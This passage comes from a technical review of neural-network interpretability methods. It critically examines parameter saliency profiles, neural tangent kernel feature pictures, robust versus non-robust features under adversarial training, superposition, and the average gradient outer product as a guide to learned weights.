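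Whichever filters are chosen, the map partly reflects the ordinary input gradients, as any input map for a loss does. The cosine distance probably removes some of this effect, because a pixel that makes the network more wrong tends to raise many scores together. It can't remove all of it, because after μ_k is subtracted, a 10% increase in every raw gradient wouldn't increase all the standardized scores by the same proportion. The absolute value discards the sign, so the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the chosen scores.

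### Do the salient filters matter?

Most of the tests used a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, and the ImageNet validation set. For each misclassified image, Levin and colleagues switched off the most salient filters by setting their weights, and the biases applied to their outputs, to zero. Switching off 100 filters reduced confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for random filters and no change for the least salient. Switching off about 30 corrected 12% of the errors, the most for any number of filters.

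The correct class gained much less confidence than the wrong class lost. Its confidence rose by no more than about 1.5%, peaking when about 20 filters were off, and then fell. Most of the confidence lost by the wrong class evidently went to other wrong classes. Switching off salient filters also reduced confidence on images the network had classified correctly, and adding small random noise to the filters had much the same effect on errors as removing them. These results show that the network's answer depends heavily on the salient filters, whether the answer is right or wrong. The filters needn't be faulty, because disrupting whatever supports a wrong answer will sometimes correct it.

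Levin and colleagues also looked for images with similar profiles. The nearest neighbors of a misclassified image mostly involved the same two classes, sometimes with the correct and predicted classes swapped. For a Great Pyrenees that the network called a kuvasz (another large white dog), the four nearest images were all confusions between those breeds. In a group of beagles and basset hounds, the dogs were either photographed from a high angle or shown without their legs, whose length is a main difference between the breeds. When the search used only the early layers of another network, VGG-19, the neighbors shared basic properties such as color, while deeper layers gave more abstract similarities.

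The beagle errors plausibly share one cause, but the matching class pairs are weaker evidence of this than they seem. The profile depends on both the correct label and the network's prediction. If the network gives 90% to beagle and 10% to basset hound, and the dog is a basset hound, the loss has derivatives of 0.9 and −0.9 with respect to the two class scores. The opposite mistake gives −0.9 and 0.9. All the parameter gradients depend on these derivatives, and the profile takes absolute values, which removes the sign, so similar photographs with opposite mistakes will have similar profiles. Levin and colleagues also searched for neighbors using the network's activations, and most of the neighbors they found that way were correctly classified. But activations contain no information about the correct label, so that search was at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison would search using only the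 derivatives with respect to the class scores.

The same applies to the apparently strong evidence of clustering. Of the ten nearest neighbors of correctly classified images, 89.0% were also correct, compared with 10.8% for misclassified images. Correct images would resemble one another anyway, because they tend to have small gradients everywhere, which puts most of their scores below average.

In a preliminary test on BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words, Levin and colleagues grouped weights by matrix column instead of by filter. In one example, the model filled in "actors" where the sentence called two people architects. The five most similar sentences all stated someone's profession or nationality, and in three of them the model had also wrongly predicted "actor" or "actors". Levin and colleagues give four such examples but no overall measurement.

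### Repairing the filters

If the salient filters cause an error, correcting them should help with other errors of the same kind. Levin and colleagues took one gradient step separately on each of more than 10,000 misclassified images, updating only a few filters each time. Updating the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many images as updating the whole network. This result was nearly guaranteed, because a gradient step reduces the loss fastest where gradients are large. For comparison, they also updated random filters and the least salient filters, rescaling those updates to match the size of the salient ones, but a step of the same size still reduces the loss less where the gradient is smaller.

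The effect on other images is more informative. Updating the salient filters corrected more of each image's ten nearest neighbors than updating random or least salient ones. In the conference version, these neighbors came from ImageNet-v2, a separately collected set of photographs not used in the update or to compute μ_k and σ_k. The search included only misclassified images, so this measurement couldn't count images that were classified correctly before the update and incorrectly after it. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that the updates introduced new errors.

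Wang and Sato (2023), in *Understanding Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory*, repeated the ResNet-50 experiments and also found that switching off salient filters reduced confidence in the wrong class, with a 25% reduction for 50 filters. They then tried a simpler method, which skipped the standardization and updated high-gradient filters from the last group of convolutional layers. It beat the original ranking by 5 to 10% on every measure. The success of the repairs is therefore poor evidence that the standardized profile identifies the particular filters behind an error.

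Wang and Sato also found that the original ranking strongly favours late layers. The last two groups of layers in ResNet-50 have 9,216 filters each, but 73.6% of the top 25 came from the last group and 24.2% from the one before it. They attribute this mostly to dividing by σ_k, which is larger in early layers. They also object that scores from different filters are comparable as measures of rarity only if the gradients are normally distributed. A score of 4 is extremely rare in a normal distribution but less so in one with a long tail.

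Their alternative ranks filters by the probability of a gradient at least as large as the one observed, estimated by fitting a curve to the largest 10% of each filter's gradients on the validation images. On ImageNet, the two rankings performed about equally well. To find a case where early layers should matter, Wang and Sato trained a smaller network on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The original ranking still took 96% of its top 20 filters from the last group, compared with 40% for the alternative. Updating the filters reduced confidence in the wrong class by up to 2% with the original ranking and 6% with the alternative. Both effects are small, but they suggest the original method can miss problems in early layers.

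### Later doubts about parameter gradients

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that the same network can give different gradient rankings depending on how its weights are stored. An attention head multiplies the results of two matrices together, so doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the output unchanged, but halves the gradients for the first and doubles those for the second. Kim rescaled language classifiers this way and compared the three heads with the largest gradients before and after. In 66 comparisons, the median overlap was one of the three heads. In the most extreme pruning test, two versions of one model made identical predictions before pruning, but removing the heads with the lowest gradient scores left one with 94.84% accuracy and the other with 50.92%.

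Parameter saliency profiles are partly protected against rescaling of the weights. In a ReLU network, one can double a filter's weights and bias and halve the weights that read its output in the next layer. The filter's gradients halve on every image, but so do μ_k and σ_k, so its score doesn't change. The next layer's filters are less protected. Only some of their weights have changed scale, so those weights now have more influence on each filter's average, and the scores can shift. Kim notes that ordinary input gradients of the loss don't depend on how the weights are stored. The pixel map starts from parameter gradients, so it doesn't have this guarantee.

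The first-order estimate of how the loss changes when a weight is removed is −θ_i ∂L/∂θ_i, which depends on the weight's size as well as its gradient, as with APD's components. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) ranks parameters by this product. Setting about 1,500 parameters chosen this way to zero, out of roughly 3 billion in one language model, reduced the model's scores to nearly zero on most of the paper's tests. Removing the same number chosen by gradient or weight alone did much less damage. A filter with large gradients and tiny weights could therefore rank first in a saliency profile even though removing it would have little effect.

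In *Restoring without Forgetting*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) average gradients along a path instead of using a single gradient. They train one network to reproduce its input and another to repair damaged images, then average the loss gradients at 50 points on the straight line between the two networks' weights. They multiply this average by the difference in weights to score each filter. The score measures what changed between the two networks, so it suits a newly learned task better than an isolated mistake.

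None of these experiments has a known right answer about which filters caused an error. Planting faults in a model could provide one. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted faults in ResNet-50 and three other vision models and asked an AI agent to find and repair them without using gradients. It repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 intact ones alone. One fault overwrote eight rows of a weight tensor with noise. In a convolutional layer, each row is a filter, so the same fault could directly test whether parameter saliency ranks the eight damaged filters highest.

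### Are the pixel maps right?

The main evidence for the pixel maps is a photograph of a great white shark that ResNet-50 labelled "killer whale". The map for the ten most salient filters highlighted a seal and a boat. Levin and colleagues masked parts of the picture and ran the network again:

| Masked area | Confidence in "great white shark" | Confidence in "killer whale" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.07% | 78.36% |
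| Seal | 11.83% | 53.47% |
| Seal and boat | 43.93% | 24.24% |
| Seal, boat and less salient areas | 58.73% | 12.88% |

Masking a person or some of the water, neither of which the map highlighted, made the wrong answer more likely. Levin and colleagues also pasted the seal and boat into 40 other shark photographs, and confidence in "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by an average of 3.75%. They suggest the network associates killer whales with a combination of sea creatures and man-made structures, since many killer whale photographs in ImageNet contain something like the boat.

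This is good evidence that the seal and boat contributed to the error, but weaker evidence about the role of the ten filters. Levin and colleagues point out that the filters' scores fell by 80% as they masked more of the picture, but the scores are computed from the loss's gradients, and the loss fell too. The derivative of the loss with respect to the "killer whale" score is the network's confidence in that class, which fell by 84%. For "great white shark", the derivative is the network's confidence in that class minus 1, which shrank in magnitude by 57%. Gradients throughout the network depend on these derivatives, so the scores of many other filters probably fell sharply too. A better test would be to recompute the map for ten less salient filters. If the new map also highlighted the seal and boat, the choice of filters would matter little.

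A larger experiment, on many images, gives the maps some support. Levin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on half of ImageNet's training images and collected its errors on the other half. They then masked the most salient areas outside the box that marked the correct object. On average, confidence in the correct class rose and confidence in the wrong class fell, and both changes were statistically significant at the 5% level. Masking the same number of random pixels outside the box produced no significant change (p = 0.854 and 0.695). Scattered pixels are a weak comparison, though, because removing them leaves most objects recognizable. Masking the areas that an ordinary saliency map highlights for the wrong class would show whether computing saliency through the filters adds anything.

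Levin and colleagues compared some of their maps with Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights the image regions supporting a class. Grad-CAM tended to mark whole objects, while their maps picked out finer details and sometimes the background. In the shark photograph, their map emphasized the boat and sky much more than Grad-CAM did. They judged these differences by eye. They also replaced the network's weights with random ones, a few layers at a time, and found that the map changed, so it doesn't depend only on the image.

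The other published examples include a Dalmatian labelled as a soccer ball, a leopard labelled as a jaguar, and a junco (a small bird) that the network mislabelled because of the background. Masking the most salient 5% of pixels corrected each error, but Levin and colleagues had searched for images where this masking raised confidence in the correct class by at least 25%. On other images, masking lowered that confidence because the salient pixels covered the object the network was supposed to recognize.

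## Why do some features look like shapes in the pixels and others like noise?

The seal and boat in the map of the shark photograph were easy to recognize, but other maps look like television static. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, found that some of these noisy maps come from features that help predict the correct label, so noise doesn't necessarily mean that the method has failed.

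### One picture for each eigenvector

Tsilivis and Kempe started from the kernel formula f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarities to the training examples. The kernel matrix is the sum of λ_i u_i u_iᵀ over its eigenvectors, and its inverse is the same sum with 1/λ_i in place of λ_i. The prediction therefore splits into one function for each eigenvector:

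f_i(x) = (u_i·y / λ_i) Σ_j u_ij K(x_j, x)

Here u_ij is the entry of u_i for training example j, and u_i·y measures how well the eigenvector u_i lines up with the correct answers. Each f_i is called a feature and is visualized by its gradient with respect to the pixels.

For the kernel of a finite network, this picture is a rescaled input map. The sum over j is the score that Lin gives to new inputs, which equals σ_i φ_{v_i}(x), where v_i is the eigenvector's parameter direction. Since λ_i = σ_i²,

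∇_x f_i(x) = (u_i·y / σ_i) ∇_x φ_{v_i}(x)

The number in front is the same for every pixel and every input. Reversing the arbitrary sign of u_i also reverses v_i, so the picture stays the same.

For example, take the squared unit with weights (1, 0) and the training inputs (3, 1) and (3, −1), and let their correct answers be 1 and 0:

| Parameter direction | Eigenvalue | Function f_i | Values at the two inputs | Input map at (3, 1) | Picture at (3, 1) |
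|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 648 | x₁²/18 | ½, ½ | (12, 0) | (⅓, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 72 | x₁x₂/6 | ½, −½ | (2, 6) | (⅙, ½) |

The two functions contribute equally at (3, 1), although one eigenvalue is nine times the other. On the training examples, the size of each function depends only on u_i·y. If the correct answers were 1 and −1, u_i·y would be zero for the first eigenvector, so its function would vanish, but the input map would still be (12, 0). A clear input map therefore doesn't prove that the predictor relies on that direction.

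The second function is also steeper than the first at (3, 1), even though its input map is only about half as long. When σ_i is small, the training outputs respond weakly to v_i, so the formula has to magnify that response to fit the answers. This also magnifies the effect of small pixel changes, unless the input map is correspondingly small.

The pictures Tsilivis and Kempe published come from the kernels of infinitely wide networks, which they computed from exact formulas. Such a kernel depends on the architecture, not on a particular network's learned weights, and its eigenvectors don't correspond to changes in any finite list of weights. For a fully connected architecture, the kernel depends only on the lengths of the two images it compares and the angle between them. By the chain rule, each picture is then a weighted sum of the training images and the image under study, so some of its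 shapes may come straight from the training images.

These kernels were tested against real two-layer networks with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units, trained with a small learning rate. The input gradients of the networks' loss closely matched the kernel's throughout training, and attacks computed from the kernel alone eventually reduced the networks' accuracy to 0%. But these networks were wide enough, and trained slowly enough, to stay close to the theory.

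### Useful, robust and non-robust features

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes an otherwise accurate classifier give the wrong answer. For images, researchers often limit how much each pixel value can change. A simple attack changes every value by the maximum amount, in the direction that raises the loss according to the input gradient.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes these failures to patterns in the data that are highly predictive but fragile and incomprehensible to people. In one experiment, the researchers perturbed images towards a wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on them. The new network did fairly well on ordinary images, so the perturbations must have contained something predictive.

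Tsilivis and Kempe adapt the definitions slightly. With two classes, labelled 1 and −1, a feature is useful if its sign predicts the label more accurately than always guessing the more common class. Its robustness is the share of images on which the sign is still correct after the worst allowed perturbation. A useful feature is non-robust if this share is close to zero.

A made-up example shows how such a feature can look like noise. Suppose each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers that vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each number is assigned a random plus or minus sign, which is the same in every photograph. Photographs of cars have every number shifted by 0.01 in the direction of its assigned sign, and photographs of airplanes have it shifted by 0.01 the other way. The feature subtracts the average photograph, multiplies each number by its assigned sign, and adds up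 the results. The total averages about 31 for cars and −31 for airplanes, with a standard deviation of 11, so the sign of the total identifies the class correctly about 99.7% of the time. An attacker who can move each number by 0.031 can shift the total by about 95, which makes its sign wrong almost every time.

The gradient of this total is the random pattern of signs, so an accurate picture of the feature would be pure static. If the shift were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the total would average about 307 for cars and the same attack could no longer reverse it, but the picture would look just as random. Robustness depends on how strong the pattern is relative to the allowed perturbation, so a robust feature may be unrecognizable to people.

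### What the pictures showed

Tsilivis and Kempe used handwritten digits from MNIST and small color photographs of cars and airplanes from CIFAR-10. They measured each feature's usefulness on held-out images and its robustness to a one-step attack against that feature alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.031, for CIFAR-10.

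For a photograph of a car, images of the five features with the largest eigenvalues looked fairly similar across seven architectures. The fourth feature seemed to represent the photograph's dominant color, and the fifth seemed to capture horizontal edges. These judgments were made by eye. Since all the kernels used the same photographs, the similarity may reflect the data as much as the architectures.

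Among the first 100 features, those with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many others were useful but not robust, and their pictures looked random to people. The one-step attack probably overstates robustness, because the definition requires the worst perturbation and a longer search may find a worse one than a single step does.

This ordering helps explain why input gradients often become noisier during training. In the infinite-width theory, a network trained for time t with learning rate η has learned a share 1 − e^(−ηλ_i t) of function i. In the squared-unit example, when the network has learned 99% of the first function, it has learned 40% of the second. The network therefore learns the functions with small eigenvalues last. Tsilivis and Kempe saw the gradients go from coherent to noisy. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) proves a related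 result for regression. If training stops at the right time, the error under attack is as small as any method can guarantee, up to a constant factor. Fitting noisy training data exactly leaves the predictor vulnerable.

Tsilivis and Kempe tried to make a classifier robust by discarding its non-robust features. They ranked the features by robustness and built predictors from only the highest-ranked ones. On cars and airplanes this gave some robustness, which peaked at an intermediate number of features. On MNIST, no selection gave both reasonable accuracy and robustness. One reason may be that they counted a feature as robust if its accuracy under attack was clearly above zero, so a "robust" feature could still misclassify most attacked images. They had also attacked each feature separately, whereas an attack on the combined predictor can exploit weaknesses in several features at once. *Adversarial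 Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that robust and non-robust features are entangled in real networks, which would make them hard to separate.

Recognizable features can also be the wrong ones for the task. Lim and colleagues used the same method to picture features in a two-layer convolutional network. When the task was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of each kind appeared against the matching background in the training photographs, the features with large eigenvalues focused on the background. In a task about hair color, they focused more on the edges of the face or the background than on the hair. A feature's eigenvalue also doesn't determine how much the feature matters. In the linear model they analyzed, moving a cluster of examples further from the origin raises its feature's eigenvalue but can lower the feature's weight in the decision.

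### How adversarial training changes the kernel

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist perturbations by training it on perturbed images. In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) compared how adversarial and standard training affect the kernels of finite networks. They used ResNet-18, an image classifier, and visualized the four leading eigenvectors of the kernel for its "dog" output, computed from 500 CIFAR-10 training images.

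They adjusted an image to make its parameter gradient point as nearly as possible along v_i, or directly away from it, rather than using the input gradient at a given photograph. For a v_i of length 1, this means raising or lowering the tangent response divided by the length of the parameter gradient. The division stops an image from scoring highly just because all its gradients are large.

The pictures looked like pure noise before training. After 100 epochs, those from standard training contained edges but were mostly uninterpretable, while those from adversarial training clearly resembled particular classes. Eigenvectors for the other outputs looked very similar. This is good evidence that adversarial training changes the leading directions, but we can't tell from four eigenvectors how many of the others became recognizable.

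Infinite-width kernels also describe networks before training, but their pictures show colors and edges, while those from an untrained finite network look like noise. This is because derivatives in a finite network pass through the particular random weights it started with, and the pattern of those weights averages out only as the network becomes very wide. Loo and colleagues found that attacks computed from a ResNet-18's initial kernel didn't transfer at all to the fully trained network, so features of an initial kernel are a poor guide to what such a network has learned.

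They also tested what the trained kernels contained. They froze each kernel and fitted a new linear predictor to the network's parameter gradients, using only unperturbed images. The allowance for attacks was 4/255:

| Training that produced the kernel | Accuracy of the network under attack | Accuracy of the new predictor under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 0% |
| Standard | About 0% | 41.4% |
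| Adversarial | 51.8% | 55.5% |

The middle row suggests that the standard network's final kernel contained robust features that the network hardly used. Loo and colleagues explain that the network had fitted most of the data early, while its kernel was less robust, and the improved kernel came too late to change its predictions much. Attacks on the new predictors were also much less effective against the original network. A trained network may therefore make little use of an eigenvector of its own kernel, even if that eigenvector gives a recognizable picture. The figures in the last column may be too high, because the attack was designed for ordinary networks and might not find the worst perturbations for these predictors.

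Tsilivis and Kempe also followed finite networks' kernels through 200 epochs of training on MNIST and all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Under adversarial training, the kernel rotated further from its starting point than under standard training but settled sooner, and its size ended up orders of magnitude smaller. With multi-step attacks, the largest eigenvalues made up a larger share of the total. They concluded that the network had come to depend more on its most robust features.

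That conclusion is plausible but indirect. They didn't measure the robustness of these networks' eigenvectors, and the squared unit shows that a larger eigenvalue need not mean a larger contribution. Loo and colleagues found that adversarial training produced a kernel with a higher effective rank, meaning its eigenvalues were more evenly spread. Both findings can be true because Tsilivis and Kempe squared the eigenvalues, which emphasizes the largest, while effective rank depends more on the rest. Still, together they make it hard to argue that the network simply concentrates on a few leading features.

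### Noise without a predictive pattern

Some noisy maps may instead come from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and activating one feature partly activates others. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that adversarial attacks look like noise because they disturb many unrelated features that overlap with the target. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet-18, they could only test the effect of adversarial training, and they measured superposition indirectly, by how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations.

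The overlap can produce strange-looking input changes even in a linear network. Suppose five classes, numbered in order, have directions evenly spaced around a circle, and each class has one input, which adds to the hidden vector along that class's direction. The most efficient small change that moves the network's answer from class 1 towards class 2 raises input 3 by 1.12 units and lowers input 5 by the same amount, while inputs 1 and 2 change by 0.69 each. A map of this change would be brightest at inputs 3 and 5, whose classes seem unrelated to the decision.

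*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) derives the general formula and compares its predictions with actual attacks on linear networks. The average cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with about zero for random perturbations. This agreement is not very surprising, because in a linear network the formula is just the input gradient of the difference between two class scores, and the attacks follow gradients too. The experiments on nonlinear image classifiers are more informative. The paper reports that attacks on these networks also have the structure that the overlaps predict.

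Superposition and non-robust features can also combine. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the strong ones 30 times as large. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while standard training dropped none at two of these levels. The result is clean partly because the attack was so large relative to the weak features. Its allowance was 10% of the average input length, or roughly 1 at the highest sparsity, while no weak feature ever exceeded 0.2.

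Researchers also disagree about whether non-robust features count as features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes their usefulness, arguing that a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone if they were as useful as natural features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of weights.

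A noisy input map could come from any of these causes, and its appearance doesn't reveal which. Using the tangent response to classify held-out images provides more evidence. If the response predicts the label or another known property, the map belongs to a predictive feature, however random it looks. If it predicts nothing, interference or a blind spot becomes more likely, although the direction could still track a property that nobody has labelled.

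## Does averaging over many inputs show what the weights have learned to read?

A saliency map or input map describes a network at a single input, and the map for the next photograph may look quite different. To find what the maps have in common, one can average over many inputs. Averaging the gradients themselves works poorly, because a pixel that raises the output on one image and lowers it on another can average to zero. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) avoids this by multiplying each gradient by its own transpose first:

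G = (1/n) Σ_i ∇_x f(x_i) ∇_x f(x_i)ᵀ

G has one row and one column per input coordinate. For a unit vector z, zᵀGz is the average squared rate at which the output changes as the input moves along z. The top eigenvector of G is therefore the direction to which the output is most sensitive on average. If a network has several outputs, G is the sum of their matrices.

For a two-dimensional example, take f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with inputs spread evenly over the four quadrants:

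| Signs of x₁ and x₂ | Gradient | Squared slope along (1, 1)/√2 | Squared slope along (1, −1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| +, − | (1, 0) | ½ | ½ |
| −, + | (0, 1) | ½ | ½ |
| −, − | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | (½, ½) | ¾ | ¼ |

G's diagonal entries are ½ and its off-diagonal entries are ¼. Its eigenvectors are the two directions in the table, with eigenvalues ¾ and ¼. One unit reads x₁ and the other reads x₂, so neither reads the leading direction, (1, 1). That direction has the larger eigenvalue only because the units are often on together. An eigenvector of G can therefore combine several features the network detects.

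### From sensitivities to weights

G contains no parameter direction, but the chain rule ties it to the first layer's weights. If W is that layer's weight matrix and δ is the gradient of the output with respect to Wx, then

∇_x f = Wᵀδ

Every input gradient is a linear combination of the rows of the first layer's weight matrix, W. *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Nyström, 2026) starts from the resulting identity, G = WᵀQW, where Q is the average of δδᵀ. If W maps an input direction to zero, so does G. The converse can fail because later layers may cancel the contribution of a direction that W weights heavily.

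If Q were a multiple of the identity matrix, G would be proportional to WᵀW. Each diagonal entry of WᵀW is the sum of the squared weights on one input coordinate, so for images the diagonal can be displayed as a picture of which pixels have the largest weights in the first layer. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022; published in *Science* in 2024), Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues proposed that training makes G proportional to WᵀW. They call this the neural feature ansatz, where an ansatz is a working assumption judged by its results. It also covers later layers, with gradients taken with respect to each layer's input. Later versions let WᵀW be proportional to G^α for some positive α.

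In networks that classified face photographs by features such as smiling or wearing a necktie, the two first-layer matrices had correlations between 0.970 and 0.998 on four tasks. On 121 tasks with tabular data, the median correlation was above 0.85 across the layers of a network with five hidden layers. In the tabular experiments, Radhakrishnan and colleagues started the first layer near zero and subtracted each layer's initial weights before computing WᵀW. The tabular correlations therefore apply only to the changes that training made to the weights.

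Correlation can also be high when the matrices differ in important ways. In the two-unit example, W is the identity, so the entries of WᵀW are 1, 0, 0 and 1, while those of G are ½, ¼, ¼ and ½. The two lists are linearly related, so their correlation is exactly 1, but only G has a leading direction. Cosine similarity, which doesn't subtract the mean, gives 0.894 for the same pair. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, measured a cosine similarity of 0.915 between WᵀW and the fifth root of G in an untrained five-layer network. Some of the agreement in trained networks may be equally uninformative about what the weights have learned.

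The more convincing evidence that the average is useful doesn't depend on the ansatz. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs, and it reached 90.79% accuracy. The diagonals of both matrices were brightest around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eye region identified from G lowered it by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance. The average thus revealed a reliance on the eyes that would have been hard to guess from the task. This was easier to see because eyes fall in roughly the same place in every portrait. If a network detected wheels anywhere in a street scene, averaging pixel by pixel would spread their signal across the picture.

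Computing G requires only a function's gradients, so it also works for models that aren't neural networks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues built a kernel method that repeatedly fits a predictor, computes its G, and uses G to reweight the inputs for the next fit. On 12 face tasks, the top eigenvector of the kernel method's G had a correlation above 0.99 with the top eigenvector of a neural network's WᵀW. This suggests that the leading direction reflects the task more than it reflects how one particular network solves it.

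### When the two matrices agree

The simplest proof covers training on one example x, with the first layer starting at zero and the later layers fixed. Each gradient step adds a multiple of δxᵀ to W, so every row of W remains a multiple of x. The input gradient Wᵀδ is then also a multiple of x, and both matrices are multiples of xxᵀ. With many examples, the rows can mix different inputs, so the argument no longer holds. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' most general theorem allows deep ReLU networks and any first layer, but it assumes that the later layers are infinitely wide and have random, untrained weights. This in effect makes Q a multiple of the identity.

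Tansley and colleagues proved a result for networks in which every layer trains, provided there are no nonlinear steps. Suppose f(x) = W₂W₁x, and the two layers are balanced, meaning that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ. Then

G = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀW₁W₁ᵀW₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²

so W₁ᵀW₁ is the square root of G. With L layers it is the Lth root. If the output's average squared slope is 16 times as large along one eigenvector as along another, the first layer's squared weight differs by a factor of 4 in a two-layer network and 2 in a four-layer one. The depth changes the proportions but not the eigenvectors. Layers that start out balanced stay balanced if training takes very small steps, and weight decay gradually balances layers that don't.

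In nonlinear networks, the rule may not hold for any power. The two-unit function above is Tansley and colleagues' counterexample. G and all its positive powers have nonzero off-diagonal entries, while WᵀW has none, even though the network fits its target perfectly. Adding a third unit with input x₁ + x₂ and an output weight of zero makes WᵀW exactly four times G, so the two can match perfectly even when some weights have no effect on the output.

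Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived a replacement for the ansatz. When training with weight decay of strength λ has converged, the pull of the decay, λW, exactly offsets the average gradient of the loss. Multiplying that balance by Wᵀ gives, for the first layer,

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σ_i ∇_x ℓ_i x_iᵀ

where ℓ_i is the loss on example i. The formula pairs each gradient with the input itself, whereas the AGOP pairs it with a second copy of the gradient. In five-layer networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the formula generally matched WᵀW better than the AGOP did. That is less of an achievement than it sounds, since the formula has to hold wherever training comes to rest. It also matched poorly for most of the training run, and it requires weight decay. Its main use is to show what a correct relation looks like, and therefore when the AGOP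 will depart from it.

Nyström requires only that G and WᵀW share their eigenvectors, which is a weaker condition than proportionality. The two-unit counterexample meets it trivially, because every vector is an eigenvector of the identity. In Nyström's experiments, training did not always produce even this weaker agreement. As the error fell about a thousandfold, the mismatch between the weights and the pattern of active units didn't shrink with it, and one measure of mismatch between weights and sensitivities sometimes grew before levelling off. Disagreement can also be hidden in G = WᵀQW, because multiplying by W on both sides shrinks any mismatch along directions with small weights.

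### One function, many sets of weights

There is a more basic limit on what G can reveal. G depends only on the function a network computes, and different weights can compute the same function. For example, four ReLU units can compute f(x) = x₁ like this:

½ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ½ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) + ½ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ½ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The first pair of units contributes ½(x₁ + x₂) to the output and the second contributes ½(x₁ − x₂), so x₂ cancels. The gradient is therefore (1, 0) everywhere, and G assigns x₂ a value of zero. But every unit gives x₁ and x₂ weights of equal magnitude, and WᵀW is four times the identity. G correctly shows that x₂ doesn't affect the output, but it doesn't show that the first layer reads x₂.

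Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) prove in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* that a two-layer network of this type with at least four units has infinitely many such solutions for any linear target, all with the same G. They also prove that if the weights start small enough and the inputs are Gaussian, ordinary training with high probability turns every unit towards the target direction or directly away from it. This happened in all 60 runs they report, across three network widths. In this setting WᵀW therefore ends up nearly proportional to G, but this is a result of training and could not have been inferred from G alone.

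The agreement between G and the weights may not hold under a different training algorithm. In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, Kumar (2026) studied an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser whose steps don't shrink as the gradient does, on networks learning a target that depends on only a few input directions. In all 33 configurations tested, the leading eigenvectors of G lined up with those directions, or were still turning towards them, while the training loss oscillated for thousands of steps. Kumar also measured the weights separately and found that they need not concentrate along the same directions. G can therefore be a good guide to what a network has learned about the task even when it is a poor guide to where the weights lie.

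### What the architecture favours before training

One can also average over networks instead of inputs. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did this to find which input directions an architecture favours before any training. They call these neural anisotropy directions (NADs), which are perpendicular to each other and ordered by how easily the architecture learns to separate data along them.

Their argument starts with the smallest possible classification task: telling the point x from the point x + v. A network separates the two well if f(x) and f(x + v) are far apart, and for small v their difference is about v·∇_x f. Take the square of this as a measure of success. Its gradient with respect to the parameters is

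2(v·∇_x f) Mᵀv

where M is the mixed derivative. Training on this pair will be fast if the output already has some slope along v and if small weight changes can easily alter that slope.

The singular vectors of M describe the second condition. Each singular value has an input direction and a parameter direction. Moving the weights along the parameter direction changes the input gradient along the paired input direction, at a rate equal to the singular value. For the squared unit with weights (1, 0) at the input (3, 1), the larger singular value is about 12.2, and its directions are close to x₁ and w₁. The smaller is about 5.9, and its directions are close to x₂ and w₂. Training can therefore change this unit's slope along x₁ about twice as easily as its slope along x₂.

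For the first condition, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues average ∇_x f ∇_x fᵀ over random initial weights, which gives a matrix of the same form as the AGOP. If the average squared slope along v is 0.01, at most 1% of random networks have a squared slope of 1 or more, so few of them already separate the pair well. The two conditions may favour different directions, but for most of the image networks they tried, the eigenvectors of this matrix were very similar to the input singular vectors of M. They used the eigenvectors because computing them was more stable.

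An experiment with artificial datasets of 32-by-32 grayscale images tested whether such preferences matter. Each image contained heavy random noise plus a faint striped pattern, added for one class and subtracted for the other. The patterns came from the Fourier basis, so each dataset used stripes of one frequency and orientation. There was no noise along the pattern, and a simple linear classifier learned every version perfectly. The large image networks ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images for every pattern, but for many patterns they failed on new images.

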